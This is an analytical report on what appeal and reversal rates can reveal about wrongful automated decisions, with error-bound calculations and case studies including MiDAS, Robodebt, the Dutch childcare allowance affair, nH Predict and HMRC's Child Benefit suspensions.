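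Other participants read about the same benefits and were told that people might be unable to challenge the AI's decisions effectively. Their feeling of lost control averaged 5.36, and they trusted the government less than those who read about officials. In a pre-test with 301 people, this version made participants less likely to agree that they could effectively challenge unfair treatment by the state.

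An efficient program might therefore reduce appeals in two ways, because people who trust it are less likely to suspect a mistake and people who feel powerless are less likely to think an objection would work. Wuttke and colleagues didn't test this, since they asked about the government in general and nobody in the experiment had received a decision. One of their two questions about trust also mentioned "quick and good decisions", so participants may partly have been repeating what they had just read about efficiency.

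### Who stays silent

Income seems to matter more for formal appeals than for informal objections. Scholars Strategy Network's *How Health Insurance Denials Induce Administrative Burdens, and How to Fix It* reports that in Yaver's survey, people with an income of $25,000 were 9 percentage points less likely to appeal than people with $100,000. Gupta's figures on who challenged unexpected bills show hardly any pattern by income. The share was 46% among people below twice the federal poverty level, 42% in the middle group and 48% among those above four times that level. Gupta counted any attempt to contact the provider or insurer, even a single phone call, while a formal appeal usually takes more work.

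Rich and poor people may keep quiet for different reasons, even when they are about equally likely to do so. Among patients who didn't challenge a bill, roughly four in ten of the best-off said the amount was too small, and a similar share said they had no time, both about twice the share among the poorest. The poorest were more likely to be unsure of their right to object (58% compared with 45%), and patients who don't know they can object haven't chosen to let a bill stand.

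The available figures on education cover denials, not appeals. *Social Determinants of Health and Insurance Claim Denials for Preventive Care* found that insurers denied 1.79% of claims from people with a high school degree or less and 1.14% from those with college degrees. The rates of denial for billing errors alone were 0.74% and 0.39%. Denials were about twice as common in the lowest income group as in the highest. The people who may find an appeal hardest to write seem to have more mistakes to dispute, at least in preventive care. Yaver found only modest differences in who gets denied across all kinds of care, and told the Center for Health Journalism in *Health insurers deny care across the board* (2026) that the real inequity lies in what happens after a denial.

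There is even less evidence on language. The Commonwealth Fund (2024) reported that Hispanic respondents were among those most often unsure of their right to challenge a bill, but they were no less likely than white respondents to challenge one (49% and 45%). Ethnicity is also a poor measure of which language someone speaks. The fund conducted its 2025 survey in English and Spanish, so it left out people who speak neither, who would presumably have the most trouble with an English letter.

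Sick people have more decisions to contest and often less energy to contest them. In a KFF study, 49% of people with three or more chronic conditions said their insurer had denied or delayed care, compared with 16% of people with none (cited in Levin-Scherz, 2026, *Those with chronic disease on employer-sponsored health plans report frequent denials*). *Rationing by Inconvenience* reports that patients in worse health and Black patients on Medicaid were less likely to win the appeals they filed. Members of these groups who expect to lose more often than others may therefore be right, and telling them the average success rate would overstate their chances.

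### Telling resignation from acceptance

Asking people who didn't appeal whether they thought the decision was right is the most direct way to tell whether they were resigned or accepted it. A researcher could draw a random sample of adverse decisions from an operator's records, contact the people who hadn't appealed, and ask whether they had seen the decision, thought it was correct when it arrived, and knew they could appeal. Those who thought it was wrong and knew they could appeal could then be asked how likely they thought they were to win and how much work they expected. Marek would say the decision was wrong, put his chances at one in five and mention the forms. The neighbour who thinks a lodger counts until December would say the decision was right.

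People's answers can depend on when they are asked. Someone who gives up in May may have decided by October that the office was probably right, since that is more comfortable than having let 1,260 euros go. The researcher could reduce this problem by interviewing some people before the appeal deadline. The researcher could also offer a random half of the sample free help with an appeal. If many more people in that half appealed than in the other, the cost had probably been holding some people back. A few who accepted the decision might use the free help anyway, so the offer would work best alongside the questions.

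The Commonwealth Fund's question about unexpected bills comes fairly close to singling out people who thought a decision was wrong but let it stand. The survey asked it only of people who had thought the service was free or covered, so the 55% who didn't object had at least started out thinking something was wrong. In the 2025 survey, nearly nine in ten people with a denial held their insurer responsible for it. About half hadn't appealed, so roughly four-fifths or more of those who hadn't must have blamed the insurer. But someone can hold an insurer responsible for a denial and still think it applied its rules correctly.

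None of the surveys described here asked people who had let an automated decision stand whether they had thought it was right.

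## What can an overseer learn when few people appeal?

An overseer who can't interview people who didn't appeal may have only the operator's records, which give the number of adverse decisions, appeals and reversals. How much the overseer can learn from these numbers depends on what other evidence a wrong decision leaves, and a wrongful refusal often leaves none.

### Refusals hide their own mistakes

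A lender learns that it approved the wrong applicant when the payments stop, but it doesn't learn when it refuses someone who would have repaid, because that person never gets the loan. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) named this difficulty in *The Selective Labels Problem*. A label is the outcome that shows whether a prediction was right, and labels are selective when earlier decisions determine whose outcomes anyone sees. In their example, bail, a court learns whether a defendant comes back for trial only if the judge releases them.

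D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes meeting the problem while advising a company that made very small loans. The company wanted to know whether a model would do better than its loan officers. Where an officer had approved a loan that the model would have refused, the repayment record showed which of them was right. Where the officer had refused a loan that the model would have approved, there was no repayment record. Anywhere from none to all of these applicants might have repaid, so the comparison gives a range instead of a single number, and the range widens as this group grows. D'Amour also notes that the lender can see bad loans, which hurt the lender, but can't see wrongful refusals, which mostly hurt the applicant.

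Some methods partly get around this problem. Lakkaraju and colleagues use the outcomes of defendants released by lenient judges to get a rough idea of how defendants refused release by stricter judges would have turned out. That doesn't help much when one program applies the same threshold to everybody. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) uses explicit assumptions about the missing outcomes to narrow the range of possibilities.

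*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gets a single answer only by making two assumptions. The first is that, among people with the same recorded details, selection is unrelated to how they would turn out. The second is that every kind of person has some chance of being selected. A program that uses only the recorded details satisfies the first assumption, but a fixed cut-off violates the second because nobody below it ever gets a loan.

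Ines's case is easier because the office could still check in June whether her lodger had left by April, whatever it had decided about her allowance. The evidence exists, but nobody looks for it unless she objects. A refused medical treatment is in between, because another doctor can judge from the file whether the patient needed it, but nobody can observe how the patient would have done with it.

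### Two equations and three unknowns

Let *e* be the share of adverse decisions that are wrong. Let *a₁* be the share of wrong decisions that people appeal, and *a₀* the share of right decisions that people appeal. Suppose for now that review is perfect, so that reviewers reverse every wrong decision that reaches them and uphold every right one. Then:

appeal rate = *e·a₁* + (1 − *e*)·*a₀*

reversal rate = *e·a₁* ÷ appeal rate

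An overseer who knows the appeal rate and the reversal rate has two equations but three unknowns, and very different values of *e* can fit. Here are two invented benefits offices:

| | Careful office | Careless office |
|---|---|---|
| Adverse decisions | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Wrong decisions | 5,000 | 40,000 |
| Share of wrong decisions that people appeal (*a₁*) | 40% | 5% |
| Share of right decisions that people appeal (*a₀*) | 2.1% | 3.3% |
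| Appeals | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Reversals | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Wrong decisions left standing | 3,000 | 38,000 |

Both offices report that people appealed 4% of decisions and won half of those appeals. They look equally good on these figures, although the careless office makes eight times as many mistakes.

The two offices differ in how strongly a mistake affects the decision to appeal. At the careful office, someone with a wrong decision is 19 times as likely to appeal as someone with a right one. At the careless office, they are only 1.5 times as likely. That could happen if its letters gave only a total, like the one Ines received, so that people could hardly tell whether they had a case. Dividing successful appeals by failed ones shows how the two things combine:

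successful appeals ÷ failed appeals = (wrong decisions ÷ right decisions) × (*a₁* ÷ *a₀*)

A high reversal rate can therefore mean that the office makes many mistakes, or that people are good at recognising them.

According to Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025), the platform removed 1.58 million items in its cybersecurity category and 0.92 million for hateful conduct in the European Union in the first half of 2025. Complaints amounted to 2.6% of the cybersecurity removals, and Meta restored the content in 94% of those cases. For hateful conduct, complaints amounted to 21% of removals, and Meta restored the content in 12% of those cases.

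Meta restored almost exactly the same share of all removals for cybersecurity and hateful conduct, about 2.5%, although complaints about cybersecurity removals succeeded eight times as often. These percentages are approximate because some complaints concern removals from earlier periods. Automation accounted for 91% of the cybersecurity removals and 49% of those for hateful conduct.

### More errors, fewer reversals

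Reversal counts can mislead even when an overseer follows one office over time, because people's willingness to appeal can change even if the office's letters and clients stay much the same. Suppose an office makes 100,000 adverse decisions a year, of which 10,000 are wrong. People appeal 30% of the wrong ones and win 3,000 reversals. The next year the errors double to 20,000, but people have heard that appealing is hopeless and appeal only 3% of them, so reversals fall to 600. An overseer who looked only at reversals would see an 80% drop and could take it for an improvement, while the number of wrong decisions left standing has risen from 7,000 to 19,400.

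An overseer may notice the problem from the other figures, depending on who has stopped appealing. Suppose people appealed 2% of the correct decisions in the first year, for a total of 4,800 appeals and a reversal rate of 62.5%. If people with correct decisions also become discouraged, and their appeal rate drops to 0.2%, the office receives only 760 appeals in the second year but reverses 79% of them. An attentive overseer might ask why so few people appealed and why so many of them won. But if people with correct decisions keep appealing at 2%, the office receives 2,200 appeals and reverses 27% of them. Appeals, reversals and the reversal rate would all have fallen, which would suggest that the office had improved.

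A rise in reversals is ambiguous in the same way. In Medicare Advantage, the share of all denials that insurers reversed on appeal rose from roughly 6% in 2019 to more than 9% in 2023, because people appealed more often and kept winning at about the same rate. Insurers may have made more mistakes, or patients and doctors may have become more willing to appeal.

In late 2024, Meta took action against 66.6 million pieces of content for adult nudity and sexual activity, about twice as many as in the previous quarter. The number of appeals stayed level, but the number that succeeded more than doubled. Davy uses these figures in *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* to conclude that Meta wrongly blocked at least somewhat more content than before.

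That seems right about the number of people, but it doesn't show that each removal was more likely to be wrong. The number of removals had also doubled, so the share that Meta reversed may hardly have changed. Davy warns against calculating Meta's accuracy from successful appeals, because some people and groups appeal much more readily than others. Davy compares the missing cases to the "dark figure" of crime, the crimes that nobody reports.

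### What the records can rule out

The records can't give a value for *e*, but they do exclude some values. If review is perfect, every successful appeal identifies a wrong decision and every failed appeal a right one. The decisions that nobody appealed could all be right or all be wrong. So:

appeal rate × reversal rate ≤ *e* ≤ 1 − appeal rate × (1 − reversal rate)

In Medicare Advantage in 2024, people appealed 11.5% of denials and insurers reversed 80.7% of those, according to the KFF figures in the earlier table. Insurers therefore reversed 9.3% of all denials and upheld 2.2% on appeal. People didn't appeal the other 88.5%, so the wrongful share could be anywhere from 9.3%, if all the unappealed denials were correct, to 97.8%, if they were all wrong.

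The distance between the two bounds always equals the share of decisions that nobody appealed. Applying the same calculation to other figures from that table and the discussion around it gives a somewhat narrower range for nursing-facility admissions and even wider ones for Kaiser and HealthCare.gov:

| Denials | Appeal rate | Reversal rate | Wrong, at least | Wrong, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
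| Medicare Advantage, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9.3% | 97.8% |
| Kaiser's Medicare Advantage plans, 2024 | 1.6% | 51.0% | 0.8% | 99.2% |
| Nursing-facility admissions, 19 companies, June 2024 | 18% | 95% | 17.1% | 99.1% |
| HealthCare.gov claims, 2024 | 0.3% | 34% | 0.1% | 99.8% |

Kaiser's minimum is less than a tenth of the Medicare Advantage average. This may be because Kaiser makes fewer mistakes, but a low appeal rate would produce a low minimum even if it didn't. The nursing-facility figure is more informative. If the reviewers were right, the companies wrongly refused at least one in six of those admissions.

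The 98% maximum for *e* is implausibly high, and a fairly mild assumption lowers it. If patients with a wrong denial are at least as likely to appeal as patients with a right one, *e* can't be higher than the reversal rate, which is 80.7%. If they are ten times as likely, *e* is about 30%. But the assumption could fail if insurers make most of their mistakes with people who rarely appeal. The higher rate of billing-error denials among people with less education, mentioned in the last section, gives some reason to worry about this.

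Reviewers can also uphold wrong decisions. When they do, the minimum is still valid but the maximum isn't, because some failed appeals were justified. The European Union's independent dispute bodies overturned platforms' decisions in about half of the cases they closed in early 2025, often after the platform had already rejected a complaint. Those cases aren't a random sample, but they make it unlikely that review is perfect.

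KFF cautions that some reversals may reflect paperwork missing from the first request rather than a mistake by the insurer. If missing paperwork explained 60% of reversals, roughly the share that one medical group blamed on administrative problems, the minimum share of denied requests that insurers misjudged on the evidence they had would fall from 9.3% to 3.7%. The patient would still have turned out to be entitled to the treatment in at least 9.3% of denials.

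### Testing a company against its own target

Knowing the minimum number of mistakes can still be useful if someone has promised to keep mistakes below a limit. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), who all work at Meta, use this idea in *Accounting for Trust and Safety* to build a test for automated content removals. They argue that appeals are a good way to establish a minimum but a poor way to estimate how many mistakes a platform makes, because the people who appeal aren't typical.

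They start with a narrowly defined set of decisions, such as removals under one policy, in one language and market, by one version of a model, during one period. *D* is the number of removals in the set, *R* the number that the platform reversed on appeal, and *F* the unknown number that were wrong by the platform's own policy. The company also declares an error budget, *b*, which is the largest share of wrong removals it is aiming for. The test depends on these assumptions:

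- Every reversal in the count belongs to a decision in the set.
- Each decision counts at most once.
- The reviewer had the same evidence as the original decision-maker and applied the same policy and standard.
- When the reviewer concedes a mistake, the removal really did conflict with the policy.
- The company fixed the error budget before it saw the results, and meant it to apply to this particular set of decisions.

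Under these assumptions, every reversed removal was wrong, so *R* ≤ *F* no matter who appeals or why. If only well-connected users with professional accounts appealed, *R* would be a very poor estimate of *F* but would still not exceed it.

Agarwal and colleagues then allow for some reversals in which the platform isn't admitting a mistake, such as when it restores content out of goodwill. If a share ε of the *R* reversals are of this kind, at least (1 − ε)·*R* removals were wrong. The company has missed its target if (1 − ε)·*R* ÷ *D* is greater than *b*.

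In their example, a platform with an error budget of 3% removes one million items and reverses 47,000 of the removals. It has therefore conceded that 4.7% of its removals were wrong. To get back down to 30,000 errors, it would have to show that at least 17,000 of the reversals, or 36.2%, weren't real concessions. So an overseer doesn't need to know ε exactly, only whether the company could plausibly have been mistaken about more than a third of the appeals it granted.

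The overseer doesn't have to wait for every appeal to arrive, because a partial count of reversals is also a minimum. The platform in the example passes its limit once 64% of its eventual reversals have come in. A platform with 150,000 eventual reversals would pass the same limit at 20%.

If the test shows a breach, Agarwal and colleagues recommend suspecting the records first. A table of restored content may mix successful appeals with items that the platform restored in bulk after withdrawing a faulty classifier, or with appeals against removals from an earlier period. They consider such a mismatch the most likely explanation for a breach. The mismatch would itself be a problem, because the company couldn't say which decisions its published accuracy figure describes.

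### No breach proves nothing

The test can show that a company exceeded its error budget, but not that it stayed within it. If the office whose errors doubled while people lost faith in appeals had declared an error budget of 2%, the test would have shown a breach in the first year, when the office reversed 3% of its decisions. In the second year it reversed 0.6%, so the test would have shown none, although 20% of its decisions were mistaken.

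Agarwal and colleagues want a passed test reported as "no contradiction detected", with a separate category for cases where the test could never have found anything. For example, if the platform lets users appeal only 2% of its removals, successful appeals can't exceed a 3% budget however bad the moderation is. They also point out that a company could pass the test by granting fewer appeals, without correcting any removals. A fall in reversals is therefore never an improvement by itself. Groups that appeal less get less protection from the test, although their silence can't produce a false finding of a breach.

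The test also misses any mistake that the reviewers share with the program. If the reviewers in Ines's city looked up each lodger in the same population register, they would uphold every wrongful cut. With no reversals, the minimum would be zero even if every affected tenant appealed.

Comparing reversals with an audit can expose a faulty measurement or assumption, but it can't show whether the platform's decisions are good. Suppose a platform reversed 25,000 removals, and an audit of a random sample put the number of wrongful removals at no more than 40,000, allowing for the margin of error. Reversals can't exceed the true number of errors, so they could pass 40,000 only if the audit's limit was too low or one of the assumptions had failed. If moderation gets worse and the audit measures this correctly, the limit rises too, and reversals still don't exceed it. Agarwal and colleagues say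 this was the first test they built, before they realised it had this limitation.

Confirmed reports from other users can reveal some of the opposite mistakes, violations that a platform left up. If a platform removed one million items, all correctly, and later confirmed 140,000 violations it had missed, it caught at most 87.7% of the violations. This assumes that the million includes items removed by any method.

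The paper is theoretical, with a plan for trying the test on real records but no results. It acknowledges that the test would be of little use if reversals usually stay far below companies' error budgets. It also measures mistakes only against a platform's own policy, so a removal that correctly applies a bad rule counts as correct. That standard suits companies, though the paper suggests publishing information that could embarrass them. The test cannot currently be used in the European Union, because the Digital Services Act requires platforms to report the accuracy of their automated tools but not to declare a target in advance.

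### Estimating the missing appeals

The opposite approach is to estimate how many wrong decisions people don't appeal. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this approach to a 2024 article by S. F. Schwemer, who noted that complaints understate the number of errors because people don't appeal every wrong decision, and proposed using an estimate of the missing share. In the notation above, the number of wrong decisions is the number of reversals divided by *a₁*. If people appeal 30% of wrong decisions, 3,000 reversals imply 10,000 errors.

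This would give an overseer the figure it wants, but a poor estimate of *a₁* can make the result badly wrong. Suppose the overseer correctly measured *a₁* as 30% in the year before people gave up appealing, and kept using that figure. The next year's 600 reversals would imply 2,000 errors when there were really 20,000. The minimum of 600 would be true but almost useless. The overseer would need a new estimate of *a₁* each time people's willingness to appeal might have changed, which it can't get from the appeal records.

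### Reversals as a measure of accuracy

Companies sometimes publish the share of decisions they reversed as a sign of their accuracy. In its report, Meta uses an "automation overturn rate", the percentage of content acted on by its automated tools that was later restored. The rate was 4.1% for Facebook and Instagram together in the first half of 2025. Meta acknowledges that "not all restores are errors and not all errors are restored", but calls the rate a roughly reliable indicator.

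Agarwal and colleagues object to accuracy figures based on complaints, though they don't accuse any company of choosing a misleading measure. Their objection applies here to the extent that restored content reflects successful complaints. An overseer can't use complaints to test a figure calculated from those same complaints, and the company can improve the figure by granting fewer of them.

The rates for individual languages on Facebook are hard to interpret for the same reason. Among unpaid posts and comments, Meta later restored 23.1% of what its tools had acted on in Italian, 10.7% in English and 5.9% in Slovenian. The tools may be much worse at Italian, or Italian speakers may be more likely to object. If Slovenian speakers rarely object, the tools could be making just as many mistakes in Slovenian as in Italian.

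Meta has also published a more direct measure. According to its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), more than 90% of removals on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram were correct, so about one in ten was a mistake, more than twice the overturn rate. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the direct measure covers the whole world, a later period and removals by people as well as programs. But one would expect a difference in this direction if many mistakes are never reversed. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) reported that wrongful removals had risen by over 100% in the last quarter of 2025. A company that tracked only its reversals would have noticed such an increase only if enough of the affected users had complained.

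## Have missing appeals hidden real failures?

Appeal records can't show how many wrong decisions went unchallenged, but sometimes a court, an auditor or a public inquiry reviews the decisions and finds out. In six well-known cases, we can at least roughly compare what people objected to with what turned out to be wrong. In some, a faulty system escaped correction because people didn't object. In others, people objected and lost, or won without changing anything for anyone else.

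| Case | Wrong decisions | Known objections | Result of the objections |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiDAS, Michigan, 2013 to 2015 | About 93% of 22,427 automated fraud findings | Many people missed the deadline | Lawsuits ended the practice |
| Childcare benefits, Netherlands | Tens of thousands of parents affected | Many appealed, some to the highest court | Judges sided with the tax authority until 2019 |
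| Robodebt, Australia, 2015 to 2019 | Money wrongly taken from 381,000 people | At least 424 tribunal rulings against the method | Individuals won and the scheme continued |
| nH Predict, United States | Not established | 0.2% of patients appealed, according to the plaintiffs | About 90% won, according to the plaintiffs |
| Exam grades, England, 2020 | No agreed measure | Street protests | Grades withdrawn in four days |
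| Child Benefit suspensions, UK, 2025 | About 14,400 of 23,800 | More than 22,500 phone calls | Process changed within weeks |

### Notices that people didn't see

In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency began using a program called MiDAS to find benefit fraud by comparing people's claims with wages reported by their employers. The program could spread a quarter's wages evenly over the weeks, so someone who had earned everything in January might appear to have hidden earnings in March. It then sent the person a questionnaire. If they didn't reply within ten days, the program could record a finding of fraud without anyone at the agency looking at the case. The agency demanded the benefits back, plus a penalty of up to four times the amount.

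Many of the questionnaires went to online accounts that people had stopped checking when their benefits ended. Some people learned of the finding only when the state took their tax refund or part of their wages, after the deadline to appeal had passed. They were in the same position as Ines's neighbour who never saw the letter.

The agency stopped making fully automated findings in August 2015, a few months after claimants sued in federal court. It later re-examined 22,427 of these findings and concluded that about 93% were wrong. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, a separate case, the Michigan Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that claimants could seek damages, and the state agreed to pay $20 million.

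Missing appeals helped to hide this failure for nearly two years, but resignation probably explains only a small share of them. People can't give up on an appeal before they know there is something to appeal. Some claimants may have seen the notice and given up, but it is unclear how many.

### Parents who appealed and lost

Dutch parents can get an allowance towards the cost of childcare. For years, the tax authority demanded a whole year's allowance back from parents it suspected of fraud or who couldn't prove they had paid their share of the cost. A hypothetical parent who had received 9,000 euros and couldn't prove a contribution of 300 might have to repay all 9,000.

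The process was only partly automated. A statistical model selected some applications for checking, but officials made the decisions, and the all-or-nothing rule came from how they and the courts interpreted the law.

Many parents objected. Some took their cases to the Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, which upheld the strict reading until October 2019. In 2021, the court published a review of its rulings and acknowledged that it had kept to that reading for too long.

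Resignation therefore can't be the main explanation. More appeals would have produced more defeats, because the judges applied the same rule as the officials. An overseer who took a failed appeal as confirmation of the decision would have counted these decisions as correct. Parents who heard about the defeats may well have decided not to appeal, but then their resignation was a result of the failure rather than its original cause.

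Journalists, the national ombudsman, a few members of parliament and a lawyer for some of the families exposed the affair. A parliamentary inquiry reported in December 2020, and the government resigned the next month. It paid 30,000 euros to every family falsely accused of fraud, according to *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024), a study of campaigns against harmful algorithms.

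### Winning without changing the system

Australia's Robodebt scheme looked for welfare overpayments going back to 2010. It took a person's annual income from tax records, divided it by 26 and treated the result as their earnings for each fortnight of the year. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in July 2023, found that this method was inaccurate and did not comply with the rules for calculating income.

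Suppose someone earns 1,600 dollars a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and claims benefits for the other half. The year's income is 20,800 dollars, which averages 800 a fortnight, so the person appears to have hidden 800 dollars of earnings in every fortnight on benefits. Australia's robodebt scheme wrongly recovered more than 750 million Australian dollars from 381,000 people, an average of nearly 2,000 dollars each, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023).

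Some of these people went to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal and won. On 8 March 2017, Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, issued the first of five decisions explaining why the scheme was unlawful. In the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*, an Australian minister cites the Commission's count of 424 cases in which the tribunal rejected income averaging for all or part of a debt.

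That is about one ruling for every 900 people affected. An overseer could have learned very little about the other debts by counting these rulings as errors. But the tribunal had rejected the method itself, and its reasoning applied to every debt based on averaging alone, so anyone who followed up a single such decision could have found the fault.

The department neither appealed Carney's decisions nor accepted them. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* reports the Commission's finding that the department "felt free to reject the reasoning in those decisions". An appeal would have taken the dispute to the tribunal's second tier and made it public. Without one, other people with the same kind of debt were unlikely to hear that someone had already won.

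The manager of the department's appeals branch told the Commission that nobody could read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year. The branch had 400 people, so that was about 33 decisions per person each year. The manager hadn't read one of the key rulings, or the 2014 legal advice that averaging would not be lawful.

The scheme lasted until November 2019, when the government conceded a Federal Court test case that Deanna Amato, who had a debt under the scheme, had brought with help from a legal aid service. Most of the people affected were targeted after early 2017, as the Australian Government notes in its response to the Commission. If the department had acted on Carney's first ruling, it could have spared many of them.

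Resignation was only one reason recipients stayed silent. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes some who couldn't answer the letters because of disadvantage, disability or distress. But recipients' silence can't explain the two and a half years after March 2017, because the department already had the information it needed by then.

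Several of the Commission's 57 recommendations were meant to stop officials from ignoring tribunal decisions again. Two years later, the government had not implemented all the recommendations, according to Open Forum's *Key Robodebt RC recommendations still not implemented two years on*.

### What is known about nH Predict

The lawsuit over nH Predict includes the most direct allegation that a company benefited from people not appealing. The tool belongs to naviHealth, the UnitedHealth subsidiary that handled half of the nursing-facility requests in the inspector general's review. nH Predict compares a patient with about six million others to predict how many days of care the patient will need after leaving hospital.

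Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, traces two widely repeated figures about the tool to the complaint that patients' families filed in November 2023. The families allege that only about 0.2% of patients appealed, and that about 90% of the appealed denials were overturned. People often misreport the second figure as a "90% error rate", though it covers only the denials that patients appealed. If both figures are right, then for every 10,000 denials patients filed 20 appeals and won 18, and nobody reviewed the other 9,980.

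The alleged appeal rate is also far below the 18% that the inspector general found for refused nursing-facility admissions, but the lawsuit is partly about decisions to stop paying for stays that had already begun. Gene Lokken, 91, for whom the case is named, had broken a leg and an ankle. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and the family then paid for nearly a year of care until Lokken died.

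A high reversal rate has better support, since the inspector general found that companies reversed 97% of the naviHealth denials that were appealed. But that figure covers refused admissions and doesn't show what part nH Predict played in them.

*Your Denial Doesn't Have to Be Correct* (Zachary, 2026) notes that UnitedHealth denies using the tool to make coverage decisions. Potter reports that naviHealth's internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the predicted number of days, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. If so, the prediction could have determined many decisions even with an employee signing each one. The company has told the court that thousands of employees took part in decisions to send notices ending coverage.

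In its *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), issued on 9 March, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota left for later the question of who or what made the decisions. The two surviving legal claims, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith, both depend on whether UnitedHealthcare kept its written promise that clinical staff and physicians would decide on insurance claims. The judge ordered the company to produce documents on how the tool works and whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' judgement, but not the tool's source code.

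The order also cites a 2024 Senate investigation that found UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. This is evidence that the company refused more care, but it doesn't show how many of the additional refusals were wrong.

Progress since then has been procedural. In May, the court's *Order Granting Defendants’ Unopposed Motion for Extension of Time* (2026) granted the company more time to hand over the documents, and its *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) moved the deadlines for evidence and for asking to proceed as a class action. In August, the families opposed a new defence about the premiums members had paid, saying UnitedHealth could have raised it months earlier (*Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend*, 2026). The case was still going on in late September.

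It is too early to say how much of this was due to resignation. If the allegations are true, nearly all of the denials went unreviewed because patients did not appeal, whether they were resigned, too ill or unaware that they could. The company would also have lost nine in ten of the appeals it did receive, a warning that gave it good reason to check the denials that nobody appealed.

### Grades withdrawn in four days

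In 2020, England's schools held no summer exams because of the pandemic. Ofqual, the exam regulator, used a statistical model to adjust the grades that teachers proposed, based partly on how each school's pupils had done in earlier years. When A-level results came out on 13 August, the model had lowered about 39% of the proposed grades. Students organised protests, and on 17 August the government and Ofqual dropped the model's grades. The exam boards returned to the teachers' assessments for everyone, including students who had not complained.

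Nobody can say how many of the grades were wrong, because the exams never took place. Teachers' grades were more generous overall, so some students probably got a better grade than they would have earned in an exam. The episode shows that an objection can stop a system quickly, but not that the replacement was more accurate.

The students hardly had time to become resigned. They all got their results on the same morning, and most knew what their teachers had predicted. They could compare grades with classmates, and many stood to lose a university place within days. Ines, by contrast, had no way of finding the other tenants.

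### Child Benefit and the missing return flights

HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families. Parents who move abroad usually lose it, but some don't report the move. To find them, HMRC had its records matched with Home Office data on airline passengers. In a 2024 pilot, experienced staff first checked payroll records and dropped anyone who was evidently still working in the UK. According to the National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), HMRC left out this step when it expanded the scheme in August 2025 because the temporary staff it had to use lacked the experience for it. By October, it had suspended payments to 23,794 people and asked them to prove they lived in the UK. HMRC says its staff, not a program, made each decision to suspend.

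The travel data was known to include trips that people had booked and then cancelled, and to leave out journeys by ferry, by train and across the land border with Ireland. A family could fly out of Belfast, come home through Dublin and appear never to have returned. HMRC opened enquiries on 826 people in Northern Ireland, and 744 of them turned out to be eligible, according to a letter to MPs from its chief executive, John-Paul Marks (2026).

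People noticed quickly, because the money stopped at once and the letter gave the reason. HMRC was handling about 4 calls a week for every 100 open enquiries in mid-September, 13 two weeks later, and 19 by early November. The Detail's *HMRC ‘urgently reviewing’ flawed benefit crackdown as families impacted across the UK* reported that about 350 families in Northern Ireland had been wrongly caught up in the scheme, and then found cases elsewhere, including a family who had flown from London to France and come back by ferry. MPs took up the complaints.

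HMRC stopped opening enquiries at the end of October. It let people confirm their eligibility by phone and brought back a simpler payroll check, which by mid-November had automatically restored payments to 5,327 people. The people who had phoned, and the journalists and MPs who had listened to them, had therefore helped thousands of others, whether or not those others had objected.

Meanwhile, HMRC said it was "confident that the majority have been suspended correctly", according to Revenuebenefits' *HMRC child benefit checks*. By late July 2026, it had closed about 23,700 cases and confirmed about 14,400 people (61%) as eligible. Some of them may not have been, since the National Audit Office thinks that accepting people's word over the phone probably lowered the standard of evidence. But most of the suspensions were evidently incorrect.

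HMRC also ended people's benefit if they didn't reply. In January 2026, about 5,600 people had not responded to letters, phone calls or other contacts, so HMRC deemed them to have left the country, according to PublicTechnology's *HMRC restores 17000 child benefit claims after data sharing bungle* (2026). At the end of December, HMRC had found only 8% of the closed cases ineligible. By the end of February, after it had closed most of the remaining cases, that share had risen to 41%.

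Many of the people who didn't reply had probably moved. Someone living in Spain may never see a letter posted to Leeds. But HMRC couldn't have told them apart from a parent in Leeds who gave up on the form. The form for people who had travelled to most European countries had 73 questions over 14 pages. Some people later got HMRC to reconsider, and the number it counted as ineligible fell from 9,600 in February to 9,300 in July.

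The count from the pilot changed in the same direction. According to Parallel Parliament's *Child Benefit*, the government first said that 933 of the 3,656 people who got an enquiry had been eligible. The audit later counted 1,411, possibly because some people HMRC had thought were abroad had since proved they weren't.

Resignation did little to delay the discovery of HMRC's main mistake. It may still be hiding wrongful terminations among the 9,300.

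### Low complaint counts as reassurance

Of the organisations in these cases, HMRC comes closest to using a lack of complaints as a defence. It told the auditors that Child Benefit complaints had not increased when the problems emerged, and that complaints and compensation had stayed low. HMRC was describing claimants' experience when it made the second point, and did not claim that low complaints proved the suspensions were right. Even so, complaints stayed flat while it was wrongly withholding money from thousands of families.

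One reason is that HMRC's figures covered complaints about Child Benefit or its compliance checks as a whole, not this scheme alone. The 23,794 people affected were about one in 290 of the families who receive the benefit, so even a sharp rise in their complaints could have been hard to see in a total for all claimants.

People also objected in ways that didn't count as complaints. By February 2026, HMRC had handled more than 22,500 calls about the suspensions, nearly one for every person affected. The problem was visible in the volume of calls but not in the number of formal complaints.

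Compensation payments were an even weaker signal. By April 2026, HMRC had paid a total of £3,200 to 51 people, about one in 280 of those it had found eligible or cleared through payroll records. Applicants had to show financial loss or distress. Others may have been satisfied with the backdated payments or not wanted to fill in more forms for HMRC.

### What makes an organisation stop

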